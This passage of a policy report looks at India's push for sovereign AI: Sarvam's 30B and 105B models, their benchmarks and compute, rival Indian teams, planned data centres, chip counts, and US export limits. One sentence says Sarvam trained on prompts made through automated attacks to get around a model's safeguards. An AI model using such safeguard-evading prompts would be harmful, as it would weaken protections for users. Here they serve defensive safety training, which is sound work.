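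The public got more from Sarvam's decision to release its models. In 2025 Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, asked why Sarvam's taxpayer-subsidised work was closed when privately funded startups were giving their models away. Kumar answered that the state was receiving equity in return for its compute, and the company then promised to open the models, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. It released them under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them. The government's special right of use therefore matters only for models that Sarvam or another team keeps closed.

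### What "trained from scratch" means

A developer that trains a model from scratch starts with random parameters and sets all of them through its own training. A cheaper alternative is to take an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and continue training it on new data. In May 2025, Sarvam released Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model that it built this way from Mistral Small, a model by the French company Mistral AI.

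Sarvam's flagship annoyed many people in Indian technology because it was a French model with extra training in Indian languages, and the government had just chosen Sarvam to build a sovereign model. Few people downloaded it at first, and Deedy Das, an American venture capitalist, called the launch embarrassing. Adapting a good open model was a sensible use of a small budget, and it gave Indian users a better product than a weak model trained from scratch would have. But it did not show that Sarvam could do the expensive first phase of training, which was the ability the state was paying for.

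Sarvam announced Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company trained both models in India on the mission's compute and built the datasets and training software itself. But it used Nvidia chips, and Nvidia engineers helped design the software that runs the 30B model for users. Several of the main techniques, including the larger model's attention method and the basis of its reinforcement learning, come from papers by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Every developer borrows published methods, so this does not make the models less Indian, but it shows how much an Indian laboratory benefits from research that Chinese laboratories publish.

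### Inside the two models

Sarvam's 105B and 30B models are both mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary language model uses every parameter for every token. Sarvam split much of each layer into 128 small networks, called experts, and added a router that scores them for each token. In the 105B model, the router sends each token to the eight highest-scoring experts, and one more expert processes every token. Only 10.3 billion of its parameters are active for any one token, according to Sarvam AI's model card, *Sarvam-105B*. The 30B model uses 2.4 billion. The large total gives a model room to store knowledge, while the small active share reduces the computation needed to run it.

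Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, leaving the others undertrained. Sarvam's router therefore scores each expert independently instead of dividing a fixed total among them, and uses an adjustable bias to steer tokens towards underused experts. The 105B model also compresses its working memory of earlier text, so it can handle documents of up to 128,000 tokens.

Sarvam trained the 30B model on 16 trillion tokens and the 105B model on 12 trillion. The text included code, web pages, mathematics, specialist knowledge, the ten most-spoken Indian languages and a good deal of machine-written material. The company says Indian languages made up a "substantial portion" but gives no percentage. It then trained the models on worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Some of the examples were for safety training on risks specific to India,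 and included prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, which Sarvam collected through automated attacks.

The rule of thumb for training compute, six operations per active parameter per token, gives:

Sarvam 105B: 6 × 10.3 × 10^9 × 12 × 10^12 ≈ 7.4 × 10^23 operations

Sarvam 30B: 6 × 2.4 × 10^9 × 16 × 10^12 ≈ 2.3 × 10^23 operations

The SB 53 threshold is about 135 times the larger estimate. The estimates leave out reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of compute, but there is no evidence that it raised the total a hundredfold.

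The estimate is also a small fraction of the compute Sarvam had. At 40% of peak speed, 4,096 H100s would finish the 105B run in about five and a half days. Mixture-of-experts training often runs less efficiently, but even at 10% of peak it would take about three weeks, and the allocation lasted six months. Much of the remaining compute probably went to failed runs, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and other models, as at any laboratory. Still, Sarvam had enough compute to train a considerably larger model, which suggests that experience and data limited it at least as much as chips.

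### General reasoning, coding and agent tests

Sarvam compared the 105B model with three open-weight models of roughly similar size: GLM-4.5-Air from China's Z.AI, gpt-oss-120B from OpenAI, and Qwen3-Next-80B from Alibaba. By Sarvam's own figures, its model was fully competitive. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), an independent test published in April, found a much larger gap. The table combines the scores from Sarvam's model card with the independent scores.

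| Test | Who ran it | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Sarvam | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Sarvam | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short coding problems) | Sarvam | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | Sarvam | 49.5 | 21.3 | – | 38.0 |
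| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | Sarvam | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | Sarvam | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 60.9 |
| Intelligence Index (a mix of tests) | Artificial Analysis | 18 | 23 | 33 | – |
| TerminalBench Hard (working in a command line) | Artificial Analysis | 1.5 | 20.5 | – | – |

Sarvam's model card gives Qwen3-Next a score of 60.9 on SWE-bench Verified, as above, but Sarvam's blog post gives it 34.46. If the higher score is correct, Sarvam's model ranks last of the four at repairing software.

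The independent results were worst for long coding tasks and factual reliability. Artificial Analysis runs a knowledge test that adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and doesn't penalize declining to answer. Sarvam 105B scored −60 and Sarvam 30B scored −72, largely because they guessed when other models abstained. The 105B model did better on some office-style agent tasks, beating GLM-4.5-Air. It uses fewer active parameters than the models that outscored it, which makes it cheaper to run and explains part of the gap.

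The two sets of scores differ because developers know the popular tests, train for similar problems and choose which results to publish. The mathematics and science scores may be accurate, but they poorly predict how the model will handle unfamiliar work.

Sarvam replaced the model's parameters on November 22, 2026, and calls the new version Sarvam-105B-1711. On eight tests of conversational agents, it averaged 73.9, against 42.6 for the February version, according to 葉 (2026), in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*. On the same tests, Kanchwala reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averaged 66.3 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged 74.0. Sarvam ran these tests itself. Flash-Lite is a fast, low-cost model that Google built for high-volume jobs such as translation and classification (Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026)). Matching it is an achievement for a company of Sarvam's size,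 but the results give little evidence of how well the model handles difficult coding or research.

A compressed copy of the new version takes up 65 gigabytes and runs on one Nvidia workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory. According to its documentation, Sarvam charges introductory prices of Rs 10 per million input tokens and Rs 25 per million output tokens until the end of 2026.

### Indian languages and documents

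Most developers design their tokens around English, so a word in Odia or Santali may break into many small pieces, which makes every sentence slower and more expensive to process. Sarvam designed its tokens for the 22 languages listed in the Indian constitution, which use 12 scripts, and reports needing fewer tokens per word than other open models. It also trained the 105B model on Indian languages typed in Latin letters and on the mix of English and local words that people use in messages.

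Sarvam tested the result with 110 English prompts, 50 for general conversation and 60 on science, mathematics and coding. It translated them into the 22 languages, each in its own script and in Latin letters. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers on fluency, correct use of the language and script, usefulness, and length. The 105B model won 90% of comparisons on average, and 84% on the technical prompts.

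This is good evidence that the model writes Indian languages better than other open models of its class. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the test scores fluency and script as well as usefulness, and translated English prompts miss much of what Indian users ask. Sarvam also needed American models to run the test, with Gemini 3 as the judge and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 writing the reference answers used to check correctness. The February model won nine in ten comparisons on this test but scored only 30.1 on Sarvam's newer Indian-language measure, where the November version scored 79.1, so the first test was probably too easy to win.

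Sarvam's best claim to match frontier systems is in reading documents. Its Sarvam Vision model, which turns scanned pages into text, has only 3 billion parameters. *India’s Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, published by the Indian accountants' institute ICAI, reports that the model beat Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT on olmOCR-Bench, a public document-reading test. The AI Track's *Indian AI Startup Sarvam Debuts 105B Sovereign Model and Indus Beta* also reports wins on OmniDocBench in English and on Sarvam's own test of Indian scripts.

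The public tests are hard to dismiss because outsiders designed them, though the scores come from Sarvam. The result is also plausible, because reading a page is a narrow task with a clear right answer, and a small model that does only this can learn from far more examples of Indian print and handwriting than a general model would see. The skill is useful because India has enormous numbers of paper records in many scripts.

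### The other teams

BharatGen has the largest reported grant. StartupTalky's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Fractal, Tech Mahindra and 6 Others* puts it at Rs 988.6 crore (about $113 million), four times Sarvam's compute bill, for a trillion-parameter model. BharatGen's early English-Hindi model, Param-1, had 2.9 billion parameters. Gnani has released a model that answers speech with speech, which suits the many Indians who would rather talk than type.

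Soket and ZenteiQ released their models in early November 2026. Soket's EKA-1 covers the 22 listed languages and English, and its chief executive said the company had tailored it to banking and cybersecurity, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). ZenteiQ's Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, with 2 and 5 billion parameters, are small enough to run on a phone. They answer questions offline using a user's own documents, and ZenteiQ is aiming them at defence, government offices and schools. The IANS article gives no scores for either company's models.

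The Chariot-1 suite of models followed on November 26. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes its maker, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, as one of the first four teams. The company is probably Gan AI under a new name, since the suite includes a speech generator and the other three teams are accounted for.

Chariot's most interesting idea is a shared alphabet. Most Indian scripts descend from one ancient script and have matching letters for the same sounds, but ordinary models treat them as unrelated symbols. Chariot maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 letters, so that what the model learns from Hindi can help it with Gujarati or Telugu. The company reports up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's system on Indian text, and a 5–8% improvement in Indian languages for the same compute. Chariot has made the method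 open source, so other researchers can check these results. If the results hold up, the method will help other Indian teams, and it cost far less than a bigger cluster would have.

### Small models or an attempt at the frontier?

The case for small models starts from what Indian institutions need. A hospital or a district office wants a system that understands local speech, keeps its data on the premises and costs little per question. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, try to make this argument mathematical. They score a model's fitness for an institution as a weighted sum:

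fitness = w₁ × capability + w₂ × trust + w₃ × affordability + w₄ × compliance with sovereignty rules

The weights add up to 1 and vary by institution. As models grow, capability rises slowly while trust and affordability fall, so beyond some size a bigger model is a worse choice. That size is smaller for institutions that put a lot of weight on trust.

The formula is useful for thinking about a purchase, but its conclusion depends on assuming that trust falls with size. Baciak and colleagues argue that larger models are harder to audit, but they leave the measurement to future work. Sarvam's models are evidence against the assumption. The 30B model made up answers more readily than the 105B one, and few auditors would consider it more trustworthy as a result. The paper takes its rate of improvement from research on how well models predict text, which understates how much better large models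 get at practical tasks. Two of its authors work for a company, Ekta.

The better argument for small models is that Indian teams are good at them. The strongest Indian results are in speech, scanned documents and low-cost conversational AI, where local data matters more than scale. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes Sarvam's strategy as making localisation and deployment part of the product. The danger is that foreign companies, which have much more money, can also improve their models in Indian languages.

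Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, thinks dependence is the greater danger. In November 2026 he warned that foreign models could make India a "digital colony" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). In July Sarvam had announced a model with more than a trillion parameters, which it is training from scratch to compete in coding, cybersecurity and scientific research. Kumar expected it within six months, by the end of January 2027 (Kanchwala, *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*).

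A trillion parameters sounds like the frontier, but the number of operations may not be. If a tenth of the parameters are active, as in the 105B model, and Sarvam trains on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 100 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

That is about an eighth of the SB 53 threshold. Sarvam could do the training in about three months on the 4,096 H100s it was allocated earlier, so the plan is feasible. The result would probably be a good open model a generation or more behind the best American ones. It could still be worth building, because a team can only learn to run large training jobs by running them.

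Sarvam also has to earn money. In November 2026 it opened Token Factory, a service that runs its own model and open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI on servers in India. Bloomberg's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) describes the anger at a champion of Indian AI selling Chinese models. Kumar replied that the GPUs were privately procured and that customers wanted their data to stay in the country. His answer is reasonable if sovereignty means control of data, but it won't satisfy people who think it means owning the model, a view Sarvam had encouraged.

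### Domestic models for defence and other critical work

On November 9, 2026, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* reported that the government would probably press defence, aerospace and other critical state-run sectors to use Indian models. Unnamed officials said this could include asking some central and state departments to avoid foreign frontier models and agents completely. Defence bodies already build their own systems for networks with no outside connection, and the government has asked them to consider the mission's models. The appeal of domestic models is clear after the loss of access to American models in June 2026. The government has not issued the plan as a rule.

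One official said that some domestic models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, which may be true on selected tests. But on the April Intelligence Index, Sarvam 105B scored 18, or 55% of the 33 scored by gpt-oss-120B, a model well below the frontier. The November version has improved, but its published gains are in conversation and Indian languages.

The domestic models look good enough for some government work. Transcribing calls, translating orders, digitising files and searching manuals require support for Indian languages and local hosting more than deep reasoning. EKA-1 and Dhīr can run on isolated networks, according to Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026), and Sarvam's model needs only one GPU. Sarvam is building a system for UIDAI, the agency behind the national identity scheme Aadhaar, to run on the agency's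 own servers.

The evidence is much worse for cyber defence, software engineering and intelligence analysis. A model that completes 1.5% of hard command-line tasks will not protect a network against attackers who use frontier systems. A model that guesses when it should decline to answer would also serve an analyst badly. Departments that gave up foreign models for this work would lose real capability, and the trillion-parameter model is the earliest plausible Indian replacement.

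The plan also treats two different risks as one. The first is that a foreign company or government will cut off access. Any open-weight model on an Indian server solves much of this problem, because nobody can withdraw a file that the ministry already holds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B would meet that need today, with better general scores than Sarvam's February model. The second risk is that a foreign developer has hidden something in the model or will stop releasing new ones, and only domestic training helps with that. This risk may justify using a weaker model for a weapons programme, but probably not for a tax office or a state software team. A blanket ban would make those offices accept a weaker model for protection they do not need.

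## The private data centres announced for India

Some officials want to keep foreign models out of critical government offices, but foreign companies are preparing to run AI inside India on a far larger scale than the IndiaAI Mission could. Commitments to build Indian data centres passed $300 billion in the year to October 2026, about 250 times the mission's five-year budget, according to *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group. Very little of this has been built. All of India's data centres, including those that run ordinary websites and business software, had a combined capacity of 1.4 gigawatts around early 2026, up from 590 megawatts in 2019, according to the business news service EnterpriseAM.

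### The largest projects

A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Project | Owner | Planned power | Money | Target date | Likely users | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visakhapatnam hub | Google | About 1 GW | $15 billion | First phase in 2028 | Google and its cloud customers | Under construction |
| Jamnagar centre for Meta | Reliance | 168 MW | – | Mid-2028 | Meta | Contract signed |
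| Cloud and AI expansion | Microsoft | – | $17.5 billion | 2026–2029 | Microsoft's cloud customers | Spending plan |
| Cloud and AI expansion | Amazon | – | $35 billion | 2030 | Amazon's cloud customers | Older centres running, expansion planned |
| Tata data centres | Tata Consultancy Services | Up to 200 MW with AMD | – | – | OpenAI first | Agreements signed |

Google announced its hub in Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh, in October 2025. Construction was under way by late August 2026, according to *Google In Vizag* (Satya, 2026). The Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) reported that the registration of 425 acres of land, in the names of two companies, was complete by late September. N. Chandrababu Naidu, the state's chief minister, has promised an inauguration on August 15, 2028, according to *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (Aruna, 2026).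 Only the first phase will open that year, and the full hub will cover three campuses, according to *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026).

Google calls the hub "gigawatt-scale" but does not publish power figures for individual sites, according to The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026), so its size is uncertain. The $15 billion budget also looks small for a gigawatt. Hardware for 29,000 H100s, which need about 42 megawatts, costs about $1.5 billion, so filling a gigawatt at the same prices would cost about $36 billion. Google will probably use its own AI chips, called TPUs, at a lower cost than Nvidia's, but $15 billion may still pay for the buildings and only some of the chips. On December 1, 2026, Google and the state government announced additional plans to assemble AI hardware locally and develop logistics and clean energy, according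 to The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026). Assembling servers locally would not reduce India's dependence on foreign chips.

In June 2026 Reliance Industries, the conglomerate run by Mukesh Ambani, agreed to build a 168-megawatt data centre at Jamnagar, Gujarat, within two years, with an option to expand. Meta will lease capacity there for its global infrastructure. In a joint statement carried in The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026), the companies say the centre will use renewable power and be cooled with desalinated seawater. The statement does not include the price, the chip supplier or the capacity already running at Jamnagar.

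At about 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, the 168 megawatts Meta is leasing could run roughly 110,000 H100s. That is nearly three times as many GPUs as the whole state pool had in March 2026, and one American company would use them all. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects world AI capacity from public announcements, lists one 3-gigawatt project and two 1-gigawatt projects in India. The largest is probably Jamnagar, in which case Meta's lease covers about 6% of it.

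Microsoft and Amazon have mostly announced budgets rather than specific data centres. Microsoft's $17.5 billion is for cloud and AI infrastructure across India. Amazon's $35 billion includes $7 billion for Hyderabad, and it has also announced $8.3 billion for the Mumbai region, according to SachinBaxi Strategic Insights, a personal website that compiles such announcements. Neither total can be converted into a number of AI chips, because both companies also sell ordinary computing and storage. Both can add AI chips to their existing data centres in India, which is quicker than building new ones but harder for outsiders to count.

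Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the Tata group's IT company, has two American partners. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of TCS's data-centre unit, as part of OpenAI's Stargate building programme. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs, agreed to deploy up to 200 megawatts of AI capacity with TCS. OpenAI may end up using the AMD chips, so adding the two deals together could count the same capacity twice.

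### The $200 billion in summit pledges

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Vaishnaw said that India expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and deep tech within two years. But the largest pledges run much longer. Reliance and its telecom arm, Jio, promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Group, an energy and ports conglomerate, promised $100 billion by 2035. These two alone total $210 billion, so the minister seems to have counted about a decade of promises as two years of spending.

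The next table spreads each commitment evenly over its period. It includes the earlier Microsoft, Amazon and Google plans, on the assumption that Google spends its whole budget in two years.

| Company | Commitment | Period | Amount in the first two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and Jio | $110 billion | Seven years | $31 billion |
| Adani | $100 billion | To 2035 | $20 billion |
| Google | $15 billion | First phase in 2028 | $15 billion |
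| Amazon | $35 billion | To 2030 | $14 billion |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | 2026–2029 | $9 billion |
| Blackstone and others, in the Indian cloud startup Neysa | $0.6 billion | – | $0.6 billion |

The total is about $90 billion, less than half of what Vaishnaw expected. The true figure is probably lower, because companies usually install chips, the most expensive part, at the end of construction.

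Most of the pledges also lack the details needed to check them. Adani pledged data centres that run on renewable energy, but Nolan names no tenants or chips for them. Larsen & Toubro, an engineering company, announced a venture with Nvidia to build what it calls India's largest AI factory, meaning a data centre full of GPUs. Reliance's pledge is one of the more solid ones because it has since led to the Meta contract.

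State governments use even looser figures. Andhra Pradesh counts Rs 32.49 lakh crore (about $370 billion) of investment proposals since June 2024, according to Aruna. This figure covers all industries and is larger than Rhodium's total for all data centres in India.

### Why companies build in India

India has a very large number of ChatGPT users and is also the second-largest market for Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. But users alone do not explain the building boom, because a chatbot can answer from another continent with a delay that most people barely notice. Distance matters more for live translation, robots and self-driving cars, which are still a small part of demand.

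Data rules are one reason foreign companies are investing in data centres in India. Banks, insurers and public agencies there hold sensitive records, and many need to process them inside the country. A foreign company that wants their business has to run its models in India. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that Microsoft advertises its Indian investment as "sovereign-ready" for this reason.

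India is also a cheap place to build data centres, and Rhodium Group ranks Mumbai as the second-cheapest major hub in the world to build in, after Shanghai. *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance* (Constantin, 2026) attributes deals like Meta's to cheaper power and land. But around 80% of the cost of an AI data centre goes on chips and other IT equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour can reduce only the remaining 20% or so. Average wholesale electricity prices fell by 16% in 2025, helped by a record 50 gigawatts of new renewable capacity, but industrial customers pay much more than the cost of generation because of surcharges, duties and transmission fees.

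India offers foreign data-centre operators that serve customers abroad an unusually generous 20-year tax holiday, and state governments add concessions on land, power and duties. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the holiday could save the owner of a 100-megawatt centre more than $500 million. They think it is a poor use of public money because AI data centres are profitable enough to attract investors without it, and faster approvals would cost the state less.

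Rhodium Group expects the new centres to serve mainly foreign customers, because India is building compute faster than it can use it. The Meta lease and the design of the tax holiday both support this forecast. Rhodium also cites the low use of the government's subsidised GPUs, but this evidence is weaker because short leases and slow allocation also discourage Indian startups from using them. A bank that avoids the subsidised GPUs may still buy AI services from Amazon. Rhodium also expects Chinese developers, who are short of chips, to want to rent spare Indian capacity for as long as American rules allow them to use chips remotely.

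### What delays the projects

Getting electricity to the site takes the longest. A typical power line between states takes 30 to 36 months to build, and disputes over land can add years. India generates a lot of cheap solar power, but the grid often cannot carry it. In the second quarter of 2026, the country wasted more than 8,100 gigawatt-hours this way, 11% of its solar output. That averages about 3.7 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity of all its data centres. Data centres also run at night, when solar panels produce nothing, so operators need batteries or another source of power.

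A single data centre can need 30 to 40 separate approvals, according to Rhodium Group. Different authorities handle environmental clearance, the conversion of farmland and the grid connection, and the Lowy Institute finds that they often coordinate poorly. Colt, a data-centre operator, took six years after buying land in Mumbai to start running a 100-megawatt centre there.

Local residents in several places complain mainly about water. Activists in Andhra Pradesh want the state to stop approving data centres until there is more evidence about their effects. Google assessed the watershed around Visakhapatnam and found it under pressure, so the company chose air cooling. Air cooling saves water but uses more electricity, and much of India's electricity still comes from coal.

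*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that India's 271 data centres consumed about 150 billion litres of water in 2024. It also reports that one megawatt of capacity may consume 25.5 million litres a year. At that rate, all 1.4 gigawatts of India's capacity would use about 36 billion litres, a quarter of the national figure. The national figure may include water used at power stations, which a company cannot reduce by changing its cooling system. Even so, India's water stress is high, and two projects of the same size can have very different effects depending on their location and cooling.

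All these projects also need foreign chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia Spy Row* (2026) describes the IndiaAI Mission's reliance on Nvidia, and most private builders are similarly reliant. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply worldwide, and the American government can change the licensing terms for Indian buyers. Google is less exposed to the shortage because it orders its own TPUs, but it still has to follow American law.

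Financing is a bigger risk for Indian developers than for large American companies. Google can pay for a building from its profits and fill it with its own work. Many Indian developers borrow from local banks and hope to find tenants later, according to the opinion piece *India's Data Centre Demand Curve is in California. The Debt Lives Here* (The Core, 2026). If American companies cut their spending, those developers could be left with empty buildings and their banks with bad loans. Jamnagar is safer because Meta signed before construction.

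Local politics could also change the terms. State governments justify their concessions with promises of jobs, but data centres employ few people once they are built. Rhodium Group considers the federal tax holiday fairly secure and expects the states to be the first to reduce their support.

### How much a faster start would change

Phillips-Robins and colleagues tried to measure what these delays cost. They modelled the same imaginary data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. It draws 100 megawatts, uses Nvidia's GB200 chips and replaces them every four years. For each country they estimated the cost of construction, power and staff, the taxes, and the time before the first chips run. They then calculated the centre's value over a 12-year life:

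value = sum over years t of (revenue − running costs − taxes − capital spending) ÷ 1.06^t + discounted final value

The 1.06 means money arriving a year later is worth about 6% less. The final value is eight times the centre's average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. Revenue starts at about $10 per hour for each GB200, with chips in use 70% of the time, and falls as the chips age. For each country, the model averages the case where the owner waits for a grid connection and the case where the owner runs gas generators on site until the connection arrives.

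Of the costs tested in the model, delay had the largest effect. A one-year delay cost an American centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, while doubling the price of electricity cost $441 million. The delay cost more because it divides nearly every future dollar by 1.06.

India came fifth, behind the UAE, the United States, Finland and Canada. If Indian projects started a year sooner, India would come second, behind the UAE. The baseline leaves out the effects of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. In the model's long-war case the UAE falls to sixth, which would presumably put India first if its projects also started a year sooner.

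The ranking is sensitive to a few uncertain inputs. The 39 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow for a grid-connected Indian centre come mainly from two Colt projects, in Mumbai and Chennai, and they have only moderate to low confidence in their estimates outside the United States. They also assume that a centre earns the same revenue in every country, which is doubtful for India if local demand is weak. The ranking is also for a centre too small for frontier training, so it is weak evidence of where a company would build its largest cluster.

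A one-year speed-up is plausible for the strongest companies. Google's hub is due to open 34 months after its announcement. Reliance promised Meta a building in 24 months, the model's average for the United States. Both timelines are still promises. Smaller developers have less money and political influence to get power lines and permits quickly.

### How many AI chips are in India?

Epoch AI's database of chip imports, updated on November 12, 2026, is the best source on where chips are, but the summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives no share for India. India's chips are part of the 18% that went to countries other than the United States and China. The AI Index puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so that 18% is about 3 million, spread across India, Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and the remaining countries.

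Other figures give a rough range for India. Providers had installed about 17,300 GPUs for the state pool by June 2025, some of them weaker than an H100. Yotta later offered 8,192 B200s, equivalent to about 17,000 H100s once installed. Together, these suggest a minimum of a few tens of thousands of H100-equivalents. The maximum can be estimated by assuming that a quarter of India's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity served AI, which is probably too high. That capacity could run about 230,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, or somewhat more H100-equivalents with newer chips.

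India therefore probably has between 30,000 and 250,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.2% to 1.5% of the AI Index total. The upper end rests on a guess about how operators divide their power. The estimate will also soon be out of date, since Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by TRG Datacenters, which sells data-centre services, gives a much higher figure for India. It lists 1.2 million H100-equivalents and ranks India sixth, ahead of China. But its figures for the United States (39.7 million) and the UAE (23.1 million) each exceed the AI Index's total for the whole world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the world total at just over 15 million, which is similar to the AI Index's.

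TRG Datacenters took its data from an Epoch AI list of AI clusters and probably counted planned clusters as if they existed. A Federal Reserve (2026) chart based on Epoch AI's data shows planned clusters through 2030. TRG's numbers also conflict. It gives the UAE about 188,000 chips with the computing power of 23.1 million H100s, so each chip would equal more than 120 H100s, while one of Nvidia's B200s equals a little over two. Its 1.1 gigawatts for India would be almost 80% of the capacity of all Indian data centres in early 2026. The 1.2 million figure may be a fair guess at what India could have if companies finish several large projects, but it does not measure what India has now.

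### Location, ownership and use

Even an exact count of chips in India would not show how much compute Indian developers can use. A chip in Gujarat can belong to a company in California and serve users in Brazil. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* counts ownership separately from use because most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

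In August 2026 Anthropic announced that customers would soon be able to run Claude inside India through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting AI models. *Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (Shinde, 2026) reports that Axis Bank, IndusInd Bank and NPCI, which runs India's main digital payment system, already use Claude. The new service lets them keep their prompts and Claude's answers in the country. But Amazon owns the chips, Anthropic controls the model, and the Indian customers pay for answers. They cannot download the model, and the service gives them no chips to train their own. If Anthropic or Amazon stopped the service, the data would still be in India but the customers would lose access to the model.

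| Case | Location of the chips | Owner of the chips | User | Open to Indian developers for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | India | Amazon | Indian banks and agencies | No, the service sells inference |
| Meta at Jamnagar | India | Probably Meta, in Reliance's building | Meta | No |
| Google in Visakhapatnam | India | Google | Google and its cloud customers | Only what Google chooses to rent out |
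| Yotta's H100s in the state pool | India | An Indian company | Sarvam | Yes, with a subsidy |

Only the Yotta chips are in India, belong to an Indian company and are open to Indian developers for training. Nvidia has partnered with Yotta, Larsen & Toubro and the cloud company E2E Networks to add capacity of this kind, according to Forrester's *India’s AI Infrastructure Bet Faces Its First Real Test*.

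If the largest projects succeed, a frontier model could be trained in Andhra Pradesh, though it would still be an American model if Google trained it. A full gigawatt of H100s, about 670,000 chips, could perform 10^26 operations in four or five days.

Hosting foreign chips still gives India some influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can tax, inspect and regulate a data centre on its territory, insist on local partners, and bargain with an owner who has already spent billions there. India could also ask for something more useful to its own developers, such as a guaranteed share of each new centre's GPU-hours at a fixed price. The best time to ask is before granting land and tax concessions, many of which India has already granted.

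## The American chip rule of 2025 and the model suspension of 2026

American companies design most of the chips in India's data centres and make the best models that Indians use, so the US government can restrict either. In January 2025 it capped the number of advanced chips that India could import, then withdrew the cap in May, two days before exporters had to comply. On June 12, 2026, it barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, then lifted the ban 18 days later. Neither measure lasted long enough to do India much damage, but most preparations that would have softened the chip cap would not have helped against the model ban.

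### The tiers and the cap

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, announced the chip rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. It is usually called the AI diffusion rule. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI "in the United States and closely allied countries" while still letting American AI spread to the rest of the world.

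The rule divided the world into three tiers. MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis from a think tank funded by India's defence ministry, counts 18 close allies in Tier 1, whose companies could buy chips with few limits. Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, were in Tier 3 and could buy almost none. India was in Tier 2 with nearly every other country, including Yemen and Singapore, a trusted American partner. Every Tier 2 country had the same cap, whatever its population.

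BIS set the cap in total processing performance, or TPP, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers:

TPP = 990 × 16 = 15,840

Each Tier 2 country could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. According to *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, BIS would normally approve licences up to the cap and refuse them beyond it. A country could negotiate a larger cap by bringing its security rules and export controls closer to America's.

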